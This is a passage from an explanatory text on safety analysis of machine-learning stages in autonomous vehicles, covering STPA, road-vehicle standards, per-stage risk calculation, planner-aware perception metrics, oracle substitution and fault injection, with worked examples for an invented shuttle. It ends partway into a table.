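A learned stage can also contribute to an accident when its output is accurate. Abhishek Gupta gives an example in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)* (2020), a summary of a paper by Colin Smith, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai. A driverless car keeps its position by following lane markings. Someone removes a few of the markings, and the car follows others nearby. It measures its distance from these correctly and stays between them, but it is in the wrong lane. The stage would pass if engineers tested only whether it measured that distance correctly.

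An experienced FMEA team might still find the bumper accident. Someone could ask what the detector does with people very close to the camera and add a row for them. A HAZOP team could discover that the planner cannot distinguish an empty street from one the detector cannot see. STPA adds a routine that leads the team to such questions even if nobody would otherwise have thought of them.

People who want a ranking have a strong objection to STPA, which lists hazards and requirements without showing which matter most. None of its five steps requires an estimate of how likely an unsafe action is. Senczyszyn and colleagues describe it as a worst-case method, in which the analyst assumes that an unsafe control action will lead to its hazard. The list can therefore include both a person stepping out at night, which might happen every week, and a coincidence that might happen once in a century,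 with nothing to separate them. An operator who can afford only one repair this year needs to know which hazard to address first.

Analysts who use STPA often get the missing information from another source. Stefanakos and colleagues graded hazards in a separate analysis with guide words, and Senczyszyn and colleagues measured success rates in a simulator. The shuttle team could likewise use STPA to list hazards and then estimate the risk of each one. The accident at the bumper would be one entry, assigned to the connection between the detector and the planner. The team could then rank the hazards without having to assign every accident to a stage.

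### A mammography robot and a drone

Stefanakos and colleagues applied both kinds of analysis to MammoBot, a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patient themselves because of the radiation. The researchers first worked with radiographers, roboticists and people with limited mobility to diagram the whole procedure, from switching on the robot to releasing the patient.

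They then went through the diagram with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems with five guide words: omission, commission (doing something when it isn't wanted), early, late and value. They graded each deviation as high, medium, low or merely an annoyance. Problems at the start of the procedure were mostly technical, such as wrong configuration. Problems of timing and sequence became more common later, especially when the robot was determining the patient's posture, moving its arms or holding still for the X-ray.

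The researchers used STPA to analyze people's actions. A radiographer might approve a posture before the patient was steady, or trigger the X-ray without checking that the patient was still. A patient might move before the robot's arms had returned to a safe position. Each of these could happen while every component of the robot was working as intended.

These findings changed the design. Originally, the robot had to respond to a radiographer's command in under a second. Now the robot must first have finished starting up, the posture must be valid and the patient must be ready. The robot must also wait for the patient to settle after a change of posture and check again after an interruption.

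The researchers applied STPA only to human actions, so it was bound to find interaction hazards. Their conclusion that many hazards come from timing and misunderstanding is more convincing because SHARD, which also covered technical faults, supported it. MammoBot is still a research prototype, so nobody can yet compare the predicted hazards with accidents in hospitals.

Senczyszyn and colleagues studied a simulated delivery drone that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. One neural network turned the drone's sensor readings into flight commands, so there were no separate stages to draw in a control structure. The researchers divided the mission into phases instead: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

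For the obstacle phase, they listed the unsafe control actions under the four headings and then looked for them in simulated flights past a tree. The drone got past the tree in every flight in calm air, 95 per cent of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. In many of the failures, it steered away too weakly or too strongly.

The drone was also supposed to stay at least 25 centimetres from any obstacle, but in calm air it sometimes came closer, even on flights that counted as successful. A team that looked only at the success rate would have missed this.

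The data hardly support the researchers' conclusion that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those in its training. One flight in twenty failed at that wind speed, and the calm-air result comes from only 20 flights. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time. The method did find a weakness, and the researchers responded by adding wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close. They leave the results for a later paper, so they have not yet shown that the remedy works.

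### What the road-vehicle standards require

Three international standards for road vehicles set out what assessors expect, which limits a shuttle company's choice of analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the standards fit together.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including their software. The analyst considers how each malfunction would affect the whole vehicle in a particular situation and assigns three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be to prevent the harm.

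The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. If severity and controllability are both above zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

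With invented ratings, a malfunction that makes the shuttle drive on towards a pedestrian might be S3, E4 and C3, since people are often in its path and it has no driver to intervene. These add up to 10, which is ASIL D. Needless hard braking might be S1, E4 and C3, which is ASIL B. The FMEA product ranked the two in the opposite order. The ASIL tells engineers how much care to take over a function. It does not depend on how often the detector fails, so they can assign it before they have any failure data.

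The ratings still depend on who gives them. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the ISO 26262 procedure to five weaknesses of camera-based neural networks: poor generalisation to new conditions, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness to altered inputs. It then rates the same weaknesses for security, by how much damage an attacker could do and how easily.

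Pavlitska and colleagues rated poor generalisation and lack of robustness as high security risks, and both can also cause accidents without an attacker. They rated implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, as a greater risk to security than to safety, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what a team should investigate, but they do not measure risk.

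ISO 26262 leaves a large gap for learned stages, because the detector can miss a woman in a dark coat when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers such misses, along with other hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the conditions or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. If a hazard's severity and controllability are both above zero, the analyst has to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion, such as the vehicle being at least as safe as a competent human driver. The analyst then turns the criterion into measurable targets for simulation and road tests. Schmitt and colleagues add that an annex to the standard describes the need to analyse how engineers trained a machine-learning component.

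Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm warn against assuming that a component with a QM label is harmless. In their example, a car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

Under ISO 26262, the researchers rated this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These add up to 6, so the function is QM (quality management) and the analysis could end there. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings require the analyst to continue. A team that followed only ISO 26262 could therefore exclude a dangerous learned stage from its analysis. The case is constructed, and the researchers assume that the remaining risk is too high, so it does not show how often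 QM components cause accidents.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements both standards when a safety-related function contains AI. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the analyst has to look for faults and errors in the AI system that could make it violate its safety requirements, find their causes and propose measures against them. Engineers also have to link every safety requirement to a data requirement. If the shuttle must detect wheelchair users, for example, someone has to specify which images of wheelchair users the training and test sets need. After release, the company must monitor the system and repeat the approval before putting any modified version into service.

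The team still chooses the method. Abbaspour and colleagues list FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and fault trees among the suitable techniques. Schmitt and colleagues complain that the standards call for systematic analysis of machine learning without prescribing how to do it, and they designed the ML FMEA to fill that gap. A company could therefore satisfy an assessor with an FMEA alone and still overlook the case of the person at the bumper.

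## How is the risk of each stage calculated?

To rank the shuttle's stages by risk, the team needs estimates in real units, such as collisions per year, instead of FMEA scores. The calculation is a single multiplication, but finding trustworthy figures for it is much harder.

### The formula

The risk of a stage over a year is

$$\text{risk} = N \times f \times (1 - c) \times s$$

Here $N$ is the yearly number of encounters, which are occasions when a failure of the stage could lead to harm. The failure rate $f$ is the share of encounters in which the stage fails, $c$ is the catch rate, and $s$ is the average harm done by an uncaught failure. If $s$ is in injuries, the result is in injuries per year.

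A stage counts as failing only if its output is wrong even though its input was right. If the detector misses a woman, the predictor makes no forecast for her, but only the detector has failed. Attributing the failure to both stages would count the same collision twice. To find the predictor's own failure rate, engineers have to test it on correct lists of people.

The shuttle's figures are all invented. It encounters pedestrians 10,000 times a year, and every collision is equally severe, so the risk can be measured in collisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that only the brake catches the detector's misses, and that the planner's wide margins and the next forecast catch the predictor's errors.

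| | Detector | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Failures per year | 10 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 99.5% |
| Collisions per year | 1 | 0.25 |

The detector carries 80 per cent of the total risk of 1.25 collisions a year, even though the predictor fails five times as often. Only 90 per cent of the detector's failures are caught, compared with 99.5 per cent of the predictor's, so a detector failure is 20 times as likely to get through (10 per cent against 0.5 per cent).

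A single average can hide differences between places. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated perception failures in several driving situations. A given probability of failure reduced safety more on open road than at intersections when speed was high, and the reverse was true when speed was low. A team can account for these differences by applying the formula to each situation separately and adding up the results. Based on this simulation, a team working on a slow shuttle might check the intersections first.

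### When the brake shares the detector's camera

The manufacturer might save money by connecting the emergency brake to the detector's camera instead of a separate sensor. Glare, darkness or dirt that hides a person from the detector would then often hide her from the brake too. If the brake caught only 20 per cent of the misses, eight of the ten would lead to collisions. The predictor would still account for 0.25, so the total would be 8.25 collisions a year, and the detector's share would rise to 97 per cent.

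Testing the two parts separately might not reveal this common cause. The detector still misses one person in 1,000, and on a bright test track the brake may stop for obstacles as reliably as before. But the catch rate is the conditional probability that the brake works *when the detector has already failed*, so the brake's overall success rate can't replace it.

Even separate sensors can fail together if the same conditions impair both. Suppose 9,000 of the shuttle's encounters happen by day and 1,000 at night, and the detector misses two people by day and eight at night. A brake with its own sensor works 99 per cent of the time by day but only half the time at night. It works in about 94 per cent of encounters overall, and applying that average to all ten misses gives 0.6 collisions a year. The true figure is about four, because eight of the misses happen at night, when the brake fails half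 the time.

A common cause also limits how much a better brake can reduce collisions. If 2 per cent of the detector's ten yearly misses come from something that also disables the brake, there will be 0.2 collisions a year even if the brake never fails for any other reason.

### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities that components fail. The method uses importance measures like those introduced earlier. For the shuttle, let $Q$ be the probability of a collision in one encounter. As before, $Q_{\text{fail}}$ is the value of $Q$ when a given part is certain to fail, and $Q_{\text{ok}}$ is its value when that part is certain to work.

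Birnbaum importance is $Q_{\text{fail}} - Q_{\text{ok}}$. Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the accident probability that involves a failure of the part. For a system as simple as the shuttle, it is very close to $(Q - Q_{\text{ok}})/Q$, which is criticality importance. Risk achievement worth is again $Q_{\text{fail}}/Q$.

With the brake's separate sensor, $Q$ is 1.25 in 10,000, or 0.000125. If the detector missed everyone, the brake would still catch 90 per cent of the misses, so $Q_{\text{fail}}$ is about 0.1. If it missed nobody, only the predictor's collisions would remain, so $Q_{\text{ok}}$ is 0.000025. The detector's Birnbaum importance is therefore about 0.1, its Fussell–Vesely importance is $0.0001/0.000125 = 0.8$, and its risk achievement worth is about $0.1/0.000125 = 800$. The same method gives the other rows.

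| Part | Failure probability | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 800 |
| Predictor | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 41 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 8.2 |

A part's Birnbaum importance does not depend on how often that part fails. For the detector and the predictor, it is roughly the share of failures that nothing catches.

The Fussell–Vesely values for the detector and predictor match their shares of the risk. But the whole column adds up to 1.8, because a collision after a missed person requires both the detector and the brake to fail, so it counts towards both. A team that divided its budget in proportion to these values would count those collisions twice.

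The brake's risk achievement worth is low because the brake already fails one time in ten, so losing it completely would make less difference than losing a more reliable one. If it failed once in 1,000 times, its risk achievement worth would be about 39. Ratios like this can also hide a change in the total. With the shared camera, the detector's risk achievement worth rises only from 800 to 970, although its misses cause eight times as many collisions.

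### How many failure-free encounters are enough?

A test with no failures puts a limit on how high the failure rate is likely to be, but it doesn't mean the rate is zero.

If a stage fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the probability of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. At 95 per cent confidence, the team rules out every value of $p$ that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value it cannot rule out satisfies

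$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The detector must therefore handle about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure to support a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. To support a collision rate below 1.25 in 10,000, the whole shuttle must complete about 24,000 such encounters without a collision, which would take nearly two and a half years of service.

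A shuttle that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. At a true rate of 1.25 collisions in 10,000 encounters, it would average three collisions in 24,000 encounters, with only a 5 per cent chance of none. Even a shuttle ten times safer would have only about a 74 per cent chance of avoiding a collision. If one collision occurred, the team would need about 38,000 encounters in total, with no second collision, to support the same claim.

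Catch rates take even longer to establish, because only failures count as trials. The detector fails ten times a year, and even if the brake caught all ten failures, the exact form of the bound would support a catch rate of only 74 per cent. Supporting the predictor's catch rate of 99.5 per cent would take about 600 errors in a row without a collision, or 12 years of driving. Teams therefore use fault injection to produce failures deliberately.

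The encounters also have to be independent. A camera may record hundreds of images of one pedestrian in ten seconds, but they count as one encounter. The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 encounters took place at night, the failure rate at night could still be as high as one in 100.

### Which perception errors affect the driving?

The formula uses the same average catch rate and severity for every failure of a stage. But missing a pedestrian in front of the shuttle is worse than missing one who is walking away behind it. Standard detection scores largely don't account for this difference, so researchers have looked for ways to weight each error by its effect on driving.

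Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, used a planner to set the weights. They trained a neural network on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, to predict where a car would go next from a map and a list of objects. They gave the network the true objects, then the detector's objects, and measured how far its predictions diverged. Their score, PKL, adds up the divergence over the next few seconds:

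$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position time $\Delta$ from now, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect detector scores zero.

Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from the true list. The standard nuScenes score stayed about the same whichever vehicles they removed, but PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. The researchers also showed people pairs of detection errors from the same scene that the two scores ranked in opposite order of danger. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, people agreed with PKL's ranking. These responses measure people's sense of danger, not collisions, and the researchers doubted that all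 the participants had understood the task.

PKL also measures changes of plan rather than harm, so a false alarm that stops the car can score as badly as a miss that leads to a crash. The score depends on the planner too. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-based method, cautions that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. The shuttle's team would have to use its own rule-based planner, and might have to rescore the detector after changing the rules.

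Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated the risk of a single perception failure while the vehicle is driving. Their method assumes that a monitor has already noticed the failure, perhaps because the radar reports an obstacle that the camera does not. It builds a plausible corrected scene, then simulates many possible futures for both scenes. Each future gets a cost, such as one based on how close another road user comes and how fast. The risk of the failure is

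$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

where $A$ is the cost in the scene the vehicle perceived, $B$ is the cost in the corrected scene, and $\theta$ is a limit that nearly all the perceived futures stay below. The risk is high if the plan looks safe in the perceived scene but dangerous in the corrected one.

The researchers put perception failures into 100 simulated scenarios, 24 of which ended in a collision. Their best version raised an alarm in 22 of those 24, on average 4.7 seconds before impact. It also raised false alarms in five of the other 76. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed collisions and false alarms, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for the best existing method. That method caught about as many collisions, but most of its alarms were false.

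The test was easier than real driving. The researchers made each corrected scene by adding a little noise to the true scene, so the method started with an almost perfect account of the vehicle's errors. They also designed the scenarios by hand, and 0.86 is the best result from several settings they tried on those scenarios. If every sensor missed the woman in the dark coat, the monitor would have no discrepancy to detect and the method would not start.

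### Newer ways to weight errors

A simpler approach uses only the physics of braking. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required while it was missing. If a vehicle closes on an object at a constant speed $\Delta v$ before it brakes, from a distance $R$, and takes a time $t$ to react, the necessary deceleration is

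$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

A shuttle travelling at 5 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake gently, at 1.5 m/s², to stop for a person standing 10 metres ahead. If the person is 4 metres ahead, it must brake at 5 m/s², which is above the researchers' threshold of 4 m/s² for a critical miss. They rate a false alarm by the total speed the vehicle would lose while the alarm lasts.

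Kaul and colleagues applied these ratings to three perception systems on two collections of recorded drives. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds. Counting errors could also rank the systems wrongly. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT made fewer false detections of cars than CenterPoint, but its false detections lasted longer and would have caused about 50 per cent more unnecessary braking.

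Even most errors above the thresholds are less dangerous than they appear, because the calculation ignores lanes. About 90 per cent of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the ratings to find errors to examine more closely, not to certify a vehicle as safe.

Other metrics include more parts of the risk formula. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects that could be involved in a collision and accounts for how long detection takes. *EPSM* (2025) estimates how severe the collision would be, distinguishing crashes between vehicles from crashes with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. According to both papers, a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

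A weighted score is useful only if it predicts collisions better than an ordinary one. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that its score does. The score penalises a detector more for placing an object too far away than for placing it too close, because a vehicle that overestimates the distance may brake too late. In the group's earlier simulations, this score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual measure. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

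Liao and colleagues then used a similar weighting to train a driving system that learns detection and planning together. With this weighting, the system's collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs, but its standard detection score dropped slightly. A team choosing by detection score would therefore have picked the version with more collisions.

Better detection does not always lead to better driving. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detectors at low and high image resolution, fed the results to several planners and braking controllers, and measured whether the higher resolution improved the driving decision. In most frames it made no difference. Among the frames where it did, it made the decision worse in 34 to 62 per cent, depending on the data and the planner.

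In one frame, better detection led to a worse decision. The sharper images revealed a bus that the detector had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system misjudged its position and the controller braked hard. Whether a change helped also depended on the planner. In 79 frames, the higher resolution affected both a braking controller and a learned planner, and in 40 of these it helped one and harmed the other.

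Across all 850 nuScenes scenes in the study, using the higher resolution everywhere reduced the braking controller's errors by only 1.1 per cent, and the uncertainty range included a substantial increase. An ideal selector that knew the outcomes in advance would have removed 31 per cent of them while using the higher resolution in at most one frame in five.

These findings are compatible with those of Liao and colleagues, who compared whole detectors, whereas Cong and Luong looked at single decisions. A score can rank detectors well on average without showing whether a particular correction will help. Cong and Luong's own measure has a similar weakness. When they let the simulation continue after a decision, the result eight seconds later agreed with the measure in 57 per cent of 70 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. For the shuttle, a better detector score is therefore weak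 evidence of fewer collisions until the team has tested the improved detector with the planner and the brake.

### Guessed inputs and missing failures

Small errors in the inputs can change the ranking. If the predictor's true catch rate were 98 per cent instead of 99.5, the predictor would cause one collision a year instead of 0.25, which is as many as the detector causes. The operator would need years of data to tell the two rates apart, because with only 50 predictor errors a year, a single collision could easily be chance. A careful team repeats the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values, and collects more data if the result changes which stage is riskiest.

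Measuring the failure rate in service is also difficult. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vehicle cannot directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian while driving. Engineers have to use substitutes, such as the detector's uncertainty, the weather or the time of day. These may show that a miss has become more likely, but engineers still need test data to turn them into a rate.

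A long calculation can make guesses look more precise than they are. Liao and colleagues estimated that roadside sensors could cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They assumed that automated vehicles would halve the human collision rate and that collisions would fall in a straight line as detection improved, and they acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. With a lower starting rate, the same line reaches zero collisions, which suggests that it has been extended too far to be reliable.

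The formula also treats failures of different stages as separate events, although two errors that are harmless alone can together cause a collision. The detector might place a cyclist slightly too far away while the predictor slightly underestimates her speed. The planner's margin could be large enough for either error but not both. If the two errors tend to occur together, for example in heavy rain, adding up the stages' separate risks will leave out some collisions.

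The total leaves out failure modes that nobody listed and accidents in which every stage works as documented, such as the shuttle pulling away with a person at its bumper. The National Academies expect vehicles to keep meeting new kinds of objects even in the conditions they were designed for. Engineers can test a detector on unusual objects they know about, but they cannot check before release whether those objects are representative of the ones it will meet later.

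The operator can look for omissions by comparing the calculation with the brake's log, which provides an earlier and safer check than waiting for collisions. Under the invented figures, the brake should stop the shuttle for a missed person about nine times a year. If the log shows 30 such stops, the calculation probably uses too low a failure rate for the detector, or the brake is responding to a danger that nobody put on the list.

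## How do experiments on the running system show which stage is at fault?

The shuttle's detector fails about ten times a year, so it would take a long time to measure in ordinary service how often the brake catches those failures. Engineers can learn faster by deliberately interfering with the system, usually in a simulator or on recorded data. They can replace one stage's output with the correct answer (oracle substitution) or insert an error (fault injection). If nobody knows the correct answer, they can change the input in a way that should not matter and look for stages whose output changes anyway (metamorphic testing).

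### What ordinary tests leave open

An end-to-end test runs the whole shuttle and records whether it hit anyone. That is the result that matters, but it doesn't show whether a collision happened because the detector missed the person or because the planner steered the shuttle into her.

Even a full record of every stage's output often leaves the cause of a failure unclear. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) ran two existing test generators, which search for dangerous traffic situations, on the Pylot driving software in a simulator. The generators produced 363 collisions, but the researchers could not attribute 237 of them to a single stage, typically because several stages had made errors before the impact.

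When engineers test a detector in isolation, they can count its mistakes on labelled images, but they can't tell from the count which mistakes the planner can tolerate. Isolated tests also miss interactions between stages. A predictor may do very well when tested on correct lists of people, then do badly in service because the detector's lists include people who vanish for a moment or jump sideways. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) conclude in *SETA* that engineers have to test each stage inside the full system.

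Engineers need a way to tell a stage's own errors from those caused by earlier stages. To do this for the predictor, Wang and colleagues shifted each car's true path by the detector's position error at that moment, then compared the forecast with the shifted path. A forecast that was wrong only because the detector had misplaced the car therefore did not count as a predictor error. They counted a planner error only if the planner's path ran into the forecast path of an object the detector had found.

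### Replacing an output with the correct answer

To use oracle substitution on the shuttle, the team first runs a set of simulated trips with every stage as it is and counts the collisions. It then repeats the same trips, but gives the predictor the true list of people instead of the detector's list. The fall in collisions estimates how much a perfect detector would help if the other stages stayed the same. This is the improvement potential from the table of reliability measures, now measured on the system instead of calculated from a formula. The team then does the same for the predictor and the planner.

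For driving, the correct answers can come from a simulator, which has the true position of every simulated pedestrian. *Pylot* (2021) describes a driving platform that includes "perfect" versions of many components, which read the true values directly from the simulator. For other tasks, people have to write the answers.

### A captioning system corrected by hand

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used people in this way on the captioning system described earlier. In that system, a detector lists words, a language model turns them into sentences and a ranker picks one. They chose 1,000 photographs at random from a standard collection and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to correct the stages' output and judge the captions. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its judges rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 overall.

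To correct the detector's output, the workers looked at the photograph and its list of words, removed wrong words and added missing ones. For the language model, they marked sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, and the researchers deleted these from the candidates. The workers did not see the photograph during this task because the language model does not receive it either. For the ranker, they saw the photograph with the ranker's top ten captions in random order and chose up to three, and the caption chosen most often became the new caption. After each correction, the researchers ran the rest of the system and had workers judge the result.

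| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | +11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Ranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three stages | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. The experiment put the ranker first, by more than five points.

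The ranker had an advantage, since its output is the finished caption and no later stage can spoil a correction to it. Crowdworkers also chose the new caption, and crowdworkers then judged it, but the result does not seem to depend on this. The researchers also computed CIDEr, an automatic score that compares a caption with five human-written captions for the same photograph. Correcting the ranker raised it from 0.974 to 1.087, correcting the detector raised it to 1.045, and correcting the language model raised it to 0.98, the same order as in the crowdworkers' judgments.

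The language model's small gain is harder to interpret. Workers could delete its bad sentences but could not write better ones, so the experiment measures the benefit of a stricter language model but not of a more capable one. In one photograph of an unlikely scene with a horse, the detector had found the horse from the start, but deleting sentences could not help because none of the language model's sentences described the scene.

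Correcting the ranker alone could satisfy people on at most about 81 per cent of the photographs, because for the other 19.2 per cent most workers found no good caption among the ten. Correcting all three stages reached 86.9 per cent, presumably because the earlier corrections gave the ranker better captions to choose from.

The whole experiment cost at most $1,850. Correcting the language model took $900 of that and produced the smallest gain. These figures cover only the experiment, and the stages could rank differently by how much it would cost to build better versions of them. Real repairs will also fall short of what the workers did by hand. Nushi and colleagues suggest allowing for this by feeding in only some of the corrections.

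### Entanglement

Correcting only the detector's objects gave better captions than correcting both its objects and its activities. The difference is 11 captions in 1,000, which could be chance, but some of the captions show how a more accurate word list can lead the language model to write worse captions. After workers supplied the right activities, the model had to fit those words into a sentence, and it produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

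This entanglement makes it hard to assign blame, because the value of correcting one stage depends on the state of the others. Correcting the detector gained 10.2 points with this particular language model. The same correction might gain much more with a better one, so Nushi and colleagues recommend improving the two together. Kästner and colleagues add that a model can learn to compensate for common mistakes in its input, which is why a system can get worse after engineers retrain an upstream stage.

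A team can look for entanglement by comparing the gain from correcting several stages together with the sum of their separate gains. In the captioning system, the joint gain was 29.1 points and the separate gains add up to 27.5, so the gains were nearly additive. But these figures are averages over 1,000 photographs. If a correction helps only in combination on one photograph and does damage on another, the two effects would almost cancel out in the average.

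### Sharing the credit between stages

When corrections do not add up, the credit each stage gets depends on the order in which the team makes them.

In an invented example, the shuttle's team replays 40 simulated collisions. Correcting the detector alone prevents 10, and correcting the predictor alone prevents 6. Correcting both prevents 30, because in another 14 the detector misses someone whose path the predictor would also have got wrong. If the team corrects the detector first, it credits the detector with preventing 10 collisions and the predictor with preventing 20. If it corrects the predictor first, it credits the predictor with 6 and the detector with 24.

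The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. Here the detector gets $(10 + 24)/2 = 17$ and the predictor gets $(20 + 6)/2 = 13$, which add up to the 30 collisions prevented. For $n$ stages, the value of stage $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

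where $N$ is the set of all the stages, $S$ is any set of stages that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the number of collisions prevented when the team corrects the stages in $S$. The bracket is what stage $i$ adds once the stages in $S$ are already correct. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those stages come before it.

In the earlier case of a missed pedestrian and a dirty brake sensor, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the two repairs, whereas testing them one after the other would give all the credit to whichever the team tried first.

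Analysts who forecast loan losses have the same problem. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a forecasting error among three component models, which estimate how many borrowers default, how much the lender then loses and how many borrowers repay early. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns that changing the order in which inputs are replaced can materially change the amount attributed to each one.

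The drawback is that calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of corrected and uncorrected stages. Three stages have eight combinations. Nushi and colleagues published results for five, leaving out the three with two corrected stages, so readers can't calculate Shapley values from their paper. Apollo's 18 models would have 262,144 combinations, so a team would have to estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which the models could be corrected.

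A Shapley value is also a poor guide to which stage to repair next. If the shuttle's operator fixes only the detector, that will prevent 10 of the 40 collisions, not the 17 that the Shapley value credits to the detector. The other seven are half of the 14 collisions that also require a better predictor to prevent.

### Oracle substitution on simulated collisions

Wang and colleagues used oracle substitution to check their method of assigning blame. They built a test generator that looks for collisions in which only one stage has made an error, and it found an average of about 217 per round over three rounds of testing. They reran each collision, replacing the blamed stage's output with the correct one, starting at that stage's first error in the last half second before impact.

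Correcting perception prevented 89.2 per cent of the collisions blamed on it, and correcting prediction prevented 89.3 per cent of those blamed on prediction. The remaining collisions still happened because later stages do not always use a correct list or forecast safely.

The figure was 100 per cent for both planning and control (the stage that turns the planned path into steering and braking), but this is much weaker evidence. Many paths are acceptable, so the researchers had no single correct answer to substitute and used immediate braking instead. That braking might have prevented many of these collisions whichever stage had caused them.

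The check also covers only the easier cases, because the generator selected collisions with one faulty stage. For most of the 363 collisions from the older generators, the team would have had to try the stages one by one and in combination. Wang and colleagues accept that correcting a single stage might have prevented some of those collisions too.

### Putting in deliberate errors

Oracle substitution works on failures that have already happened. When a stage seldom fails, the team can create failures to study by fault injection. The shuttle's engineers could delete a person from the detector's list just as she steps out, repeat this in many simulated situations and count how often the brake stops the shuttle in time, which measures the catch rate directly. A simulator can also produce the 600 predictor errors that would take 12 years to collect in service.

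Each injected error needs a comparison run without it. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that some safety violations in fault-injection tests would have happened without the injected fault.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a driverless car crossing a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approached from its left at up to 54 km/h, and the driverless car had to find a gap. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings with the fault injector off and 9,661 with it on. The injector altered the information passing from perception to the control software, so the results do not depend on which sensor or model might have caused the error.

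Without injected faults, about one crossing in 100 ended in a collision. With faults injected, the odds of a collision (crossings with a collision divided by crossings without) were 3.09 times as high overall, but they varied widely among the six kinds of fault.

| Injected fault | Odds of a collision, compared with no fault |
|---|---|
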